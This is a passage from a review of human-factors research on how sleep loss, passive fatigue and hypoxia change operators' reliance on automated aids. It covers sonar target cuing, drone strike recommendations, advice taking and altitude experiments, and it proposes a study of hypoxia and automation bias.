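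Clegg and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because their 5 a.m. group looked at the system more often even before anything had gone wrong. However, their participants had not stayed up all night. Sauer tested his participants in the morning after a night without sleep, when the body clock is past its low point. Lost sleep and the circadian low may affect monitoring differently, but nobody has compared them directly on this task.

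Sauer's experiment also casts doubt on giving operators more data as a simple remedy. In half of the sessions, participants could look at any part of the system at any time, and in the other half only when an alarm was on. After normal sleep, they identified 71.8 per cent of faults with free access and 62.5 per cent with restricted access. After a night awake, the advantage of free access disappeared (58.7 per cent, against 64.3 per cent with restricted access). Identifying faults was a secondary task in this experiment, though the main one in Berlin, and that may be why it suffered while control of the atmosphere did not.

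### Tired people who reject good advice

Fatigue can also reduce reliance without making people more accurate. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, reports an experiment in which 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with little to do. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, an aid marked tanks in a photograph as enemy targets and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student then confirmed or overruled the recommendation. The aid was right 60 per cent of the time for some students and about 87 per cent for others.

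The students confirmed fewer recommendations as time went on, although earlier work on how tired people save effort suggested they would confirm more. Their accuracy fell as well, especially with the less reliable aid. Since there were only two possible answers, confirmations and accuracy can both fall only if people reject more correct advice (leaving aside photographs they failed to deal with in time). Rejecting correct advice is a form of disuse, and in a real operation it could mean overruling a correct warning that a tank is friendly.

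These students were tired from two hours of dull work rather than from lost sleep, but their behaviour still shows that tired operators do not always go along with the machine. It also shows that operators who come to rely on it less are not necessarily vigilant. The Berlin students did better because they looked at the evidence before deciding.

### Watching quietly and taking over

In both AutoCAMS experiments, a conspicuous alarm alerted people when something needed attention. Tired people do worse without one. Clegg and colleagues also had 47 people do four tasks at once, one of which was to watch for a red light. Detection fell from 85 per cent in the afternoon to 64 per cent at 5 a.m., but only when another task, keeping a moving target centred, was at its hardest. Performance on the other three tasks did not get significantly worse.

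Passive supervision can also make people sleepier. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared people who supervised an automated car with people who drove manually, all on their usual sleep schedules. The supervisors felt sleepier, nodded off more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention. A watchkeeper whose system rarely needs any action is in much the same position as these supervisors, unlike the Berlin students, who had to deal with a fault every few minutes.

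Another risk arises when an aid becomes unavailable. In the Berlin experiment, students with the more automated aid diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day while it was working. In the last block of the night session, when they had been awake for almost 24 hours and no longer had the aid, they took considerably longer to identify faults than at the same stage of the day session. Students whose aid had only given a diagnosis showed no such gap. They had ordered the repairs and worked the controls themselves throughout, which may have kept them in practice. The statistical evidence for this difference between the aids is borderline (p = 0.05 for the time taken to identify faults).

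Rested people show a milder version of the problem. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students who had used the most automated aid became slightly worse at manually keeping oxygen within limits, while students with less automated aids improved with practice.

A larger experiment also links fatigue to trouble taking over from automation, but does not suggest that the link is stronger with more automation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. One system highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and a more automated one moved them apart. Each system missed six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to notice and resolve themselves. Students using the more automated system took about 12 seconds longer to resolve them.

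The students rated their fatigue every three minutes on a ten-point scale. For each point above a student's own average, the odds of resolving a conflict the system had missed fell by a factor of about 1.4. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of fatigue depended on the degree of automation. They also did not replicate their earlier finding that growing fatigue made the least tired participants respond faster. None of the students had been kept awake, and those who found the task difficult may have felt more tired because of it. Failing to resolve a missed conflict was an omission error, unlike the commission error that the Berlin students avoided. Being more careful with the advice on the screen would not have helped the air traffic students, because the system gave no warning of the conflicts it missed.

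## Fatigue, advice taking and trust in target cues

Most people in the sleep experiments described so far were students who had learned their task shortly before the test. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 active-duty US military personnel with formal training in the job they were tested on. They searched sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects four times in about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the searches, an imperfect machine marked likely targets. They accepted no more of its mistakes when exhausted than when rested, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the machine less.

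### A day and a night of sonar

In real undersea threat detection, operators scroll through sonar images that unmanned vehicles have collected, and may search a whole area without finding a threat. In the simulation, each stretch of seabed contained five targets of the type participants were mainly looking for and five of other types, along with rocks, fish traps and wrecks. When participants spotted a target, they drew a box around it, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

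The aid drew a dashed circle around anything that might be the main target type, and the operator clicked to accept or reject each one. This is a low degree of automation because the aid only marks possible targets. It missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates that matched those of systems in service, and it behaved the same way in every session.

The sessions began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Half the participants had the aid in the first session and the other half in the second, so everyone did one rested search with it and one without. Everyone had it for the last two searches. Participants went without caffeine, nicotine and naps, and wrist sensors helped confirm that they stayed awake.

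| Measure, with the aid | Rested | Half past midnight | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 9) | about 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
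| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

A target counted as found only if the participant marked it, named its type correctly and accepted the aid's circle if there was one. Smith and colleagues use "misuse" for the share of false cues (wrong circles) that a participant accepted, and "disuse" for the share of correct cues that the participant rejected.

If Shaw's argument is right, people should accept more false cues as the night goes on. In the experiment, they accepted slightly fewer on average, but this is weak evidence against the argument. For each measure, the researchers compared how likely the data were if it had changed between sessions with how likely they were if it had stayed the same. The data on targets found were about 11 times as likely if nothing had changed, and the data on correct cues rejected were about ten times as likely. The data on false cues accepted were almost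 equally likely either way. The experiment therefore shows no sign that over-reliance rose, but it can't rule out a modest increase.

The aid probably does not explain why participants kept finding targets. When rested, they found 79.4 per cent of targets with it and 78.7 per cent without it. In an earlier study by the team, people doing the same simulated task performed well through a sleepless night without an aid. Smith and colleagues think skill and practice are the more likely explanation.

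These participants also had good reason to expect mistakes, because the aid circled harmless objects in every session, whereas the Berlin students had seen their aid give 36 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one. The sonar experiment therefore shows how tired people use an aid they know is fallible, but not how they would react to a first automation failure.

### Surer of their mistakes

The confidence ratings matter because the navy uses them to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise an object. Smith and colleagues measured how informative the ratings were using metacognitive sensitivity. This is the probability that a participant was more confident in one of their correct detections than in one of their false alarms, each picked at random, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separated correct detections from false alarms perfectly, and 0.5 means that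 it gave no information.

Average metacognitive sensitivity fell from 0.75 when participants were rested to 0.70 at the end of the night. Their confidence in correct detections stayed at roughly 3.6 out of 5, but their confidence in false alarms rose. The evidence for both changes is moderate. The data were about five times as likely if metacognitive sensitivity differed between the rested session and the last one as if it did not, and about three times as likely if confidence in false alarms differed.

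People who compensate for fatigue with extra effort should keep rejecting false cues and, if anything, feel less confident. These participants did keep rejecting them, but felt more confident when they were wrong. If a headquarters investigated every object that operators rated 3 or higher, it would probably make more unnecessary trips to harmless objects after a night like this.

The false alarms included both false circles that participants had accepted and objects they had picked out themselves, so their extra confidence did not necessarily reflect trust in the machine.

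### Less trust, much the same behaviour

After each search with the aid, participants filled in a 12-item questionnaire about it. The trust score averaged six of the items, including whether the aid was dependable and reliable. This score fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, with strong evidence for the change (about 25 to 1). A separate distrust score, based on items such as suspicion and wariness, did not change. Participants seem to have come to see the aid as less dependable without suspecting it of misleading them.

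This loss of trust did not lead them to reject more of the aid's correct cues. A researcher with only the questionnaire might have concluded that tired operators were about to stop using the aid.

### Fatigue or practice?

Everyone did the sleepless sessions last, so the effects of fatigue are mixed up with those of practice. The rested averages in the table combine two groups of 18 people. The group that had the aid in its first session accepted 30.9 per cent of the aid's false cues, while the group that first used it in the evening, after one practice search without it, accepted 22.7 per cent. Together, the two groups accepted 21.2 per cent at half past midnight and 23.1 per cent the next morning, both very close to the rested evening group's rate. Practice could therefore explain the apparent improvement overnight.

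The same comparison suggests that most of the fall in metacognitive sensitivity may not be due to lost sleep. The rested group that had the aid in the first session scored 0.78 and the rested evening group scored 0.71, about the same as the sleepless scores of 0.71 and 0.70. But the two rested groups were small and made up of different people, so the gap between them may be due to chance. In the searches without the aid, the evening scores were no lower than the morning ones (0.75 and 0.73), which suggests that practice or time of day does not generally make confidence less informative.

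Trust could also have fallen because participants kept seeing false circles. Smith and colleagues favour fatigue as the explanation, partly because participants' ratings of their familiarity with the aid did not change. This is weak evidence, because people can learn more about a system's faults without feeling more familiar with it. In their conclusion, Smith and colleagues accept that fatigue, repeated use or both may have reduced trust.

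Participants also worked faster as the night went on, either because they had become more skilled or because they wanted to finish. The researchers timed whole searches rather than how long each person spent examining a circle, so the experiment can't show whether tired operators checked the cues more or less carefully.

A sleepless session without the aid would have shown whether the aid itself affected tired people's confidence. Smith and colleagues say they could not fit one in because these specialists were available only during a limited training period. They also had to keep the aid's accuracy secret for security reasons, so nobody outside the project can work out how much reliance was justified. Accepting 23 per cent of false cues means about two mistakes in a search area with ten false cues, and 23 in one with a hundred.

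### Taking advice after a night awake

Sonar operators either accept a cue or reject it, but people often take advice only partly. A commander who expects a convoy to need four hours may hear an estimate of six and settle on five. Researchers measure this by asking for an estimate, giving advice and then asking for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the size of the revision as a share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice:

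weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, used this measure with 96 students, 46 of whom had been awake for 24 hours. The students estimated the distance by air between 30 pairs of European cities. After each first estimate, they saw another that they were told came from someone who had done the task earlier. Suppose a student first estimates 400 km for Paris to Amsterdam, sees the adviser's estimate of 500 km and gives a final answer of 450 km. The student has moved 50 km of the 100 km gap, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

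Sleepless students averaged 0.43 and rested students averaged 0.34. With the same first estimate and advice, the average sleepless student would have ended at 443 km and the average rested student at 434 km.

The students learned that one of their two advisers had ranked 7th out of 100 people for accuracy and the other 52nd, and they knew which one was advising them each time. Sleep loss raised the weight they gave the weaker adviser from 0.22 to 0.34. For the better adviser, the weight was 0.47 among rested students and 0.53 among sleepless ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

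Following a mediocre adviser more closely sounds like a mistake, but it was not necessarily one. The weaker adviser's estimates were wrong by about 55 per cent. The rested students' own first estimates were wrong by about 46 per cent, and the sleepless students' by about 52 per cent. If a student's error is h and the adviser's is a, and the errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, then the best weight to give the advice is roughly:

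h² / (h² + a²)

This gives a best weight for the weaker adviser of about 0.41 for rested students and 0.47 for sleepless ones. Both groups gave that adviser less weight. For the better adviser, whose estimates were wrong by about 16 per cent, the best weight was around 0.9, and both groups gave far less. Studies of advice taking commonly find that people give advice too little weight. On this rough calculation, lost sleep moved the students closer to the best weight.

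The students' accuracy partly supports this. Advice from the better adviser reduced the sleepless students' errors by 27 percentage points and the rested students' errors by 20, and both groups ended up wrong by about 23 per cent. With the weaker adviser, errors fell by 5 points among sleepless students and 8 among rested ones, a difference that may be due to chance. Giving this adviser extra weight did not noticeably help the sleepless students.

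A weakness of the formula is that it ignores the direction of the revision, so a student who is told 500 km and moves from 400 km to 380 km scores 0.2, as if they had moved towards the advice. If sleepless students revised their answers more erratically, they would appear to take more advice than they did. But they gained more from the better adviser, so at least some of their revisions were probably towards the advice.

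### Checking more and deferring more

The sleepless students in Berlin checked advice more, while those in Häusser and colleagues' experiment followed it more. These findings may be compatible because the tasks differed. The Berlin students could click on a reading to see whether the diagnosis was right, but the students estimating distances had no map and could only decide how far to believe the adviser.

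Both groups may have been responding sensibly to tiredness, which gives people reason to check advice when they can and to give it more weight when they can't. Häusser and colleagues similarly suggest that sleepless people take more advice to cope with their poorer thinking, and they cite earlier studies in which people's confidence fell along with their performance when they were short of sleep. But they did not measure confidence themselves, and the sonar operators grew more confident in their false alarms. Another possible explanation they offer is that tired people have less self-control and so give in to social influence more easily.

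Sleep-deprived people may also prefer information that takes little effort to use. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015) had 29 people choose between a certain sum and a gamble, once rested and once after a night awake. A typical choice might be between $4 for certain and a 25 per cent chance of $40. The chance of winning is shown on the screen, but the person has to multiply to see that the gamble is worth $10 on average. After a night awake, participants relied less on this kind of calculation and more on the chance of winning, but their appetite for risk did not change.

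An adviser's estimate is also on the screen, so a tired person may give it more weight for the same reason. This is an inference, because these participants received no advice. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues also found the shift only when people were choosing between possible gains, not possible losses, and officers often have to choose between possible losses.

Findings about human advisers may also not fully apply to machines. People may give in to another person out of politeness, or because they don't want to seem arrogant, and neither motive applies in quite the same way to software. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review, notes that people may judge the competence of human and AI advisers differently, depending on the decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applied the same measure to AI advice in pathology and found an average weight of 0.48, or 0.54 when participants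 had to hurry. The experiment did not deprive participants of sleep, so it can't show whether sleepless people would move further towards a machine's estimate, as they did towards a person's.

An air defence operator may face both situations in one night. The same exhausted person might check one label carefully while the raw radar return is available, then accept the next more readily than usual because the radar is jammed.

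### Choosing how much to hand over

Time-on-task fatigue can occur without sleep loss, and researchers call it passive fatigue when it comes from having too little to do. In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews describes a driving simulator experiment that compared passive fatigue with fatigue from hard work. Some drivers had to steer against gusts of wind, while others sat in a car that drove itself. When a van pulled out at the end, those in the self-driving car were the slowest to brake and steer.

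Those drivers had no choice about the automation. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) let some drivers switch to full automation during a monotonous 35-minute drive, while others had to drive throughout. Among those given the choice, drivers who were fatigued at the start were more likely to use the automation. This is the clearest evidence in this section that fatigue makes people hand more over to a machine.

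Drivers who had the option of using automation finished as tired and stressed as those without it. For the last five minutes, everyone drove manually and had to respond to an emergency, and the group that had been offered automation was slower to start steering. The drivers who used the automation also became more distressed, especially those prone to fatigue. Matthews asks whether this could be a vicious circle, in which tired people hand over control and feel worse as a result. It's hard to be sure, because the 44 users had chosen the automation themselves and may have differed from the 49 non-users in other ways. The slower steering is better evidence because it comes from comparing everyone who had the option with everyone who did not.

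*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* studied drivers on real roads in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. With a strong comparison group, automation seemed to cause less fatigue than some earlier research had suggested. Drivers caught sleeping in a partly automated car might also have fallen asleep in an ordinary one.

Students supervising simulated drones did the opposite of Neubauer and colleagues' tired drivers, confirming fewer of the aid's recommendations about enemy tanks as two hours passed. Wohleber reports that the work was easy, with an average workload rating of about 36 out of 100, but that the students became much less engaged. At first they agreed with the aid more often than its accuracy warranted, and by the end less often. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue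 On Performance And Reliance*, Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) also note that agreement fell less when the aid was more reliable.

The fall may have happened because the students saw evaluating the aid's advice as an extra task and gave it up as they tired. An easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, showed no clear trend. The experiment recorded only whether each answer matched the recommendation, so it can't distinguish a student who followed the aid from one who reached the same answer independently.

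The drivers and the drone supervisors may have behaved differently because automation removed more of the drivers' work. A driver who switches on full automation no longer has to steer. A drone supervisor still has to open each photograph and click on an answer, so considering the aid's recommendation can feel like extra work. If this is correct, fatigue should make people more likely to use automation that takes over the work and to ignore automation that only advises.

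The explanation fits the two simulator experiments, but they also differed in many other ways, so it remains untested. If it is correct, it matters for weapons that crews can run in more than one mode. An exhausted crew might ignore the system's recommendations while it needs permission to fire, then switch it to fully automatic to avoid having to answer them.

Motivation also seems to affect how well tired people perform. The drone supervisors' accuracy on the tank task recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Wohleber attributes this to a final burst of effort. A sentry or radar operator who does not know when relief will arrive has no similar sign that the work is about to end.

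## Low oxygen and the ability to question a machine

Shaw bases the claim that deference is inevitable mainly on altitude, but no published experiment seems to have measured how often people who are short of oxygen accept wrong advice from a machine. Researchers have given such people memory tests, gambles and simulated combat missions. The effect of hypoxia on automation bias therefore has to be inferred from its effects on thinking, and at around 15,000 feet many of those effects are too small to support Shaw's argument.

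### How thin air affects thinking

For *Simulated Acute Hypobaric Hypoxia Effects on Cognition in Helicopter Emergency Medical Service* (2022), Falla, Hüfner and colleagues put 48 helicopter rescue staff in a pressure chamber. Air pressure fell from 974 millibars at 200 metres to 705 at a simulated 3,000 metres and 543 at 5,000. Average blood oxygen saturation was about 98 per cent at the start, 94 at 3,000 metres and 79 at 5,000. Haemoglobin keeps most of its oxygen until the pressure has dropped a long way, so saturation falls slowly at first and then steeply.

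Low oxygen affects the brain early because the brain uses a lot of energy and stores almost none. *Effects of Acute Hypoxic Exposure in Simulated Altitude in Healthy Adults* (Ramírez-delaCruz, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) reports that more blood flows to the brain to make up for the shortage, but that this stops working when hypoxia is severe. The hippocampus, which is essential for memory, is especially vulnerable. Low oxygen also affects the prefrontal cortex, so Shaw's argument has a sound starting point.

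Ramírez-delaCruz and colleagues combined 37 studies of 925 healthy adults at simulated altitude. The average exposure was about an hour at roughly 3,500 metres (11,500 feet). Each effect size below is the difference in scores between people with low and normal oxygen, divided by the normal spread. Negative numbers mean worse performance with low oxygen. The last column shows where an average person with low oxygen would rank among 100 people with normal oxygen, where 50th would mean no effect.

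| Ability | Studies | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Rank from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 24 | −0.23 (−0.38 to −0.07) | 41st |
| Accuracy | 13 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) | 42nd |
| Working and short-term memory | 9 | −0.93 (−1.68 to −0.17) | 18th |
| Attention | 10 | −0.06 (−0.23 to 0.11) | 48th |

The effects on reaction time and accuracy are small. The effect on memory looks large, but the nine studies disagreed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one situation. There was no clear effect on attention, and the confidence interval includes only small effects on these tests. The effect may be larger at higher altitudes. *The influence of hypoxia and prolonged exercise on attentional performance* reports that climbers' attention suffered at 5,800 metres but not at 3,800.

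The studies with the least oxygen tended to find that accuracy was as good as normal or better, while some with milder hypoxia found it was worse. Ramírez-delaCruz and colleagues suggest that people who are very short of oxygen slow down to avoid mistakes. The results may also just be inconsistent. Petrassi, Gaydos and colleagues (2011) reviewed research at 8,000 to 15,000 feet for the US Army and concluded that cognitive tests often gave different results under similar conditions. They also found that the lowest altitude at which hypoxia causes deficits was still unclear.

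### Aircrew and mountain troops

As soldiers adapt to altitude, their breathing deepens and their blood gradually comes to carry more oxygen. Laboratory experiments allow little time for this, so they are much more like a helicopter crew's climb to 15,000 feet in minutes than a week's walk up. (A sudden loss of cabin pressure at much greater heights is different again, because a pilot may have only seconds of useful consciousness.)

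*Cognition and Neuropsychological Changes at Altitude* (Bliemsrieder, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52 studies and found that hypoxia impaired performance in 33 of 51 laboratory tests (65 per cent) but only 41 of 122 field tests (34 per cent), although the average altitudes were almost the same. People in the field were often also cold, tired and sleeping badly, which should have made their results worse. The reviewers think acclimatisation most likely explains the difference.

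Their own figures only partly support this. Climbing on foot allows more time to adapt than going up by car or cable car, yet 32 per cent of results were impaired after an active ascent and 34 per cent after a passive one. The laboratory figure also depends heavily on two studies, which together supplied 14 of the 33 impaired results. Acclimatisation probably helps, but a count of tests can't show how much.

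Other evidence suggests that the first days matter most. *Nutritional Needs in Cold and High-Altitude Environments* (1996), a National Academies volume on military field operations, describes people taken to 4,300 metres (14,110 feet). On mood scales, they rated themselves dizzier and less clear-headed within hours of arriving, and worse after a day. Their scores were back to normal by the second day. An officer flown up to a mountain headquarters might therefore be worse off the next day than on arrival. However, people can feel clear-headed before their thinking has fully recovered, and *Mechanism, prevention and treatment of cognitive impairment caused by high altitude exposure* describes noticeable impairment over the first one to two weeks.

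A gradual ascent does not always prevent impairment. In *Caudwell Xtreme Everest*, trekkers who walked up to Everest Base Camp at 5,300 metres did worse on every test there, after allowing for practice. Back at 1,300 metres, they still performed worse than they had at 3,500 metres on the way up.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to soldiers who have spent months at a mountain post. Bliemsrieder and colleagues excluded studies of military personnel and studies that first tested people a month or more after they arrived.

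### Pilots at 15,000 feet

The nearest thing to a test of hypoxia and automation took place at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. Researchers wanted to develop automation that could detect an impaired pilot and respond, so they needed a safe way to impair pilots. Stephens, Kennedy and colleagues tried mild hypoxia on 57 professional pilots (*Mild Normobaric Hypoxia Exposure for Human-Autonomy System Testing*, 2017).

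The pilots wore masks that supplied either a sea-level mixture or air with 11.2 per cent oxygen, equivalent to 15,000 feet, for ten minutes at a time. They took cognitive tests, did several computer tasks at once and flew a simulator, holding their speed within 10 knots and their altitude within 100 feet. Low oxygen did not significantly reduce performance on any of these tasks. The researchers concluded that the impairment was too weak for testing automation, and the experiment included no decision aid.

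The pilots rated the simulated flight as more demanding when they were hypoxic. That would fit Hockey's compensatory control model, in which people maintain performance by working harder. But the paper reports a t value of 1.81 and a p-value of 0.0036 for overall workload, and that t value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so the extra effort is less certain than the reported p-value suggests. The lack of impairment is also uncertain, because the pilots seem to have done the high-altitude run last each time, and practice could have hidden a small decline in performance.

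Stephens, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Effects on Task Performance and Psychophysiological Measures of Performance During Normobaric Hypoxia* that participants' heartbeat, breathing and brain-wave measurements differed under low oxygen, although their performance did not.

Holding a course for ten minutes may be too easy a test. Steinman, Groen and Frings-Dresen (2021), in *Exposure to hypoxia impairs helicopter pilots' awareness of environment*, had Dutch Apache crews fly combat missions in a simulator for up to 90 minutes, once with normal air and once at the equivalent of 4,572 metres (15,000 feet). A weapons instructor who did not know which missions were flown with low oxygen recorded whether the crews handled the aircraft and its systems correctly, and whether they noticed and allowed for things around them, such as power lines, friendly troops near the target and restricted airspace.

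The seven crews with usable results missed 28 of these surrounding details when hypoxic and 12 when breathing normal air, out of roughly 90 chances in each condition. Errors in handling the helicopter did not rise significantly. With only seven crews, the difference in awareness is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), but it is the most relevant result so far. One of the details was that the crew had received the wrong target coordinates, and a crew that misses this can carry out the attack without error and still hit the wrong place.

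The same experiment also produced an accidental example of deference. The researchers changed the wind as crews approached a landing site, which made the landing direction they had been given unsuitable. Three crews did not take the change into account. In the debriefing, crews explained that they normally follow air traffic control's direction even when it isn't the best one. The researchers left this mission out of the analysis, so it isn't evidence about hypoxia, but it does show that pilots may defer out of habit.

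A later experiment suggests that hypoxic pilots can still check things accurately when they know where to look. Steinman, Groen and Frings-Dresen (*Hypoxia impairs reaction time but not response accuracy*, 2023) tested 18 military pilots in a pressure chamber at the same simulated altitude. When a T in the middle of a screen turned upright, the pilots had to decide whether an odd or even number of the four Ts around it were also upright. They could answer reliably only by looking at all four. The task imitated reading symbols on a helmet display.

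Hypoxic pilots took about a tenth of a second longer to make a decision that normally took a little more than two seconds. They did not make significantly more errors, although they corrected their first answer slightly more often (2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.9 per cent). Steinman and colleagues think the pilots gave up some speed to stay accurate. These pilots spent about an hour at altitude, so the short exposure at NASA is probably not the only reason for the different results. The helicopter crews had to notice things nobody had told them to look for, while the pilots in the chamber had four fixed places to inspect.

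### Taking chances with losses

Accepting a machine's label without checking it saves time but risks a serious mistake. A person who becomes more willing to take risks might therefore check less. The evidence that hypoxia makes people more willing to take risks is mixed.

Pighin, Bonini and colleagues (2022), in *Hypoxia and risk preferences*, had 25 students choose one bet from each of several pairs, once in normal air and once at a simulated altitude of 3,000 metres. One choice was between a 90 per cent chance of losing €3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing €27. The average loss is €2.70 for both, but the second bet is riskier because the possible loss is much larger. When the bets involved losses, the odds of choosing the riskier one were about 1.5 times as high under hypoxia as in normal air, but hypoxia made no overall difference when the bets involved gains.

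Earlier laboratory studies by Pighin's group also found more risk taking at 3,000 metres. But two field studies in Bliemsrieder and colleagues' review, at 3,269 and 3,800 metres, found no change. Both used a task in which people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. In another field study, which Falla and colleagues describe, risk taking rose after a day at 3,800 metres and fell over the next two days. In a laboratory study at 4,500 metres, people who had already adapted somewhat took fewer risks than those who had not. These last two findings fit the idea that new arrivals are the most affected.

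But sudden exposure doesn't always have this effect. Falla and colleagues gave their rescue staff the balloon task five minutes after they reached altitude and found no change at either 3,000 or 5,000 metres. They point out that their participants were about 40 on average, while those in some studies that found an effect were in their twenties. Rescue staff may also be more used to making decisions that matter.

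If the students' behaviour carries over to decision aids, users would probably check them less. Checking usually means a small, near-certain loss of time, while skipping it carries a small chance of disaster, much like the two bets. But an officer who overrules a reliable machine on a hunch also takes a risk, so greater risk taking could lead to disuse as well as over-reliance.

### Failing to notice hypoxia

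Only one of the 14 Apache pilots said after the flights that he had noticed he was becoming hypoxic, and he had not reported it at the time. All of them had trained in a pressure chamber to recognise their own symptoms. Steinman and colleagues suspect that the demanding missions kept the pilots from noticing, whereas trainees in the chamber usually sit quietly and concentrate on how they feel.

The students who chose between bets also couldn't reliably tell whether they were short of oxygen. They guessed correctly in 30 of 50 sessions, which was not significantly better than chance. Pighin and colleagues found the increase in risky choices only when students failed to recognise their condition. Awareness might therefore protect people, but the comparison was not part of the main design and involved few students.

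The rescue staff in Falla and colleagues' study rated their own performance about the same at every altitude, although they reacted more slowly at 5,000 metres. This is weak evidence of poor self-awareness, because they slowed by only about four thousandths of a second, which nobody could be expected to notice.

People may still notice that they are not at their best without realising that a lack of oxygen is the reason. By the end of their time at altitude, the pilots who counted Ts rated their sleepiness at an average of 4 out of 7 (somewhat foggy), compared with 2 near sea level. The Apache pilots also felt sleepier after the hypoxic flight. In Hockey's model, that feeling might be enough to make a person try harder, so people could compensate for a lack of oxygen they had not noticed. The Apache crews still missed more details, however.

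Noticing hypoxia is also different from knowing which of one's answers are right. *Cognition and metacognition at extreme altitudes on Mount Everest* (1990) describes an experiment on the second ability. Climbers above 6,400 metres (21,000 feet) answered general-knowledge questions as quickly and accurately as before the expedition, but their "feeling of knowing" declined. This is the sense that an answer they can't recall is somewhere in memory. The decline persisted after they returned to Kathmandu.

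These climbers had become less confident, whereas the sleepless sonar operators grew more confident in their false alarms. Low confidence could also lead to automation bias, because an officer who knows the terrain as well as ever but feels less sure may trust the machine's map over a correct memory. This is only a possibility, since the climbers were much higher than most military posts and received no advice.

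Talks, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Psychological Traits Contribute to Lake Louise Acute Mountain Sickness Score*, tested a related ability at lower altitude. They compared 18 trekkers, the day after they arrived at 2,624 metres, with 18 people who stayed in Birmingham. Participants breathed through a device, decided whether the researchers had added resistance to it and rated their confidence. The trekkers' confidence was about as good a guide to their accuracy as it had been at home. But the estimates were imprecise, the trekkers' blood oxygen had fallen only slightly, and sensing one's own breath is very different from judging a radar track.

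### What would interfere with checking

Memory is the most likely weak point because, as McGuire and Bernkopf argue, people judge an aid partly by remembering how reliable it has been. Suppose an aid has been right on 16 of the last 20 tracks, and the operator is right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the aid will be right in only 41 per cent of their disagreements, so the operator should usually overrule it. But an operator who remembers only one of the aid's four mistakes will think it is 95 per cent accurate and expect it to be right in 77 per cent of disagreements.

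Forgetting could also make an operator rely on the machine too little. The operator may remember its four mistakes better than its 16 uneventful successes, and then dismiss good advice. Hypoxia could make operators worse at judging when to rely on the machine without consistently making them rely on it more.

Checking a machine's answer also involves conflict, because people have to hold the answer in mind while considering evidence against it. *The time course of hypoxia effects using an aviation survival trainer* cites a 2012 experiment by Legg and colleagues in which reasoning problems that involved conflict were particularly hard for people at about 8,000 feet. Falla and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding no effect on complex logical reasoning. Both descriptions could be right if hypoxia affected only the conflict problems. Such an effect would matter a great deal for decision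 aids, but it needs replicating.

Slower reactions should matter much less, because a delay of a tenth of a second is trivial when a check takes five seconds. Even an air defence crew with ten seconds to decide would lose little of that time.

These findings suggest that hypoxia is most dangerous when nothing prompts the operator to check. At 15,000 feet, an operator could probably still check four readings accurately when required to open them before approving a strike, but may not realise without a prompt that the coordinates look wrong. This claim is narrower than Shaw's and would be fairly easy to test.

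### The missing experiment

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* describes a suitable task. Participants chose how to engage enemy targets in a simulated command post. An aid recommended a choice, which they could verify before acting. Its recommendations were right on all of the first 50 trials and on 160 of the next 200. The experimenters told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

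To study hypoxia, researchers could run this task near sea level and at a simulated 15,000 feet, in random order and without telling participants which was which. Each session should last at least an hour, since ten minutes had little effect at NASA. Participants would also need some trials without the aid at each altitude, so that researchers could distinguish justified deference from automation bias.

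With 40 wrong recommendations at each altitude, the experiment could measure over-reliance fairly precisely, but it would measure responses to the first automation failure less precisely. If a quarter of people at sea level followed the first wrong recommendation, researchers would need about 150 people at each altitude to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent. That is far more than any of the pilot studies had.

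Two variations would help to explain the results. The software could require participants to open the relevant data before acting on some trials, and make this optional on others. If hypoxia mainly stops people from noticing problems unprompted, over-reliance should rise only when checking is optional. The researchers could also show some participants a running count of the aid's mistakes. If poor memory causes the over-reliance, these participants should rely on the aid more appropriately.

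Mountain troops would need a separate study. Researchers could test soldiers at a post around 4,300 metres the day after they arrived, three days later and again after two weeks. A comparable group at low altitude would have to follow the same schedule, because soldiers would get better at the task with practice and researchers could mistake this improvement for acclimatisation.

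## Cold, and several stressors at once

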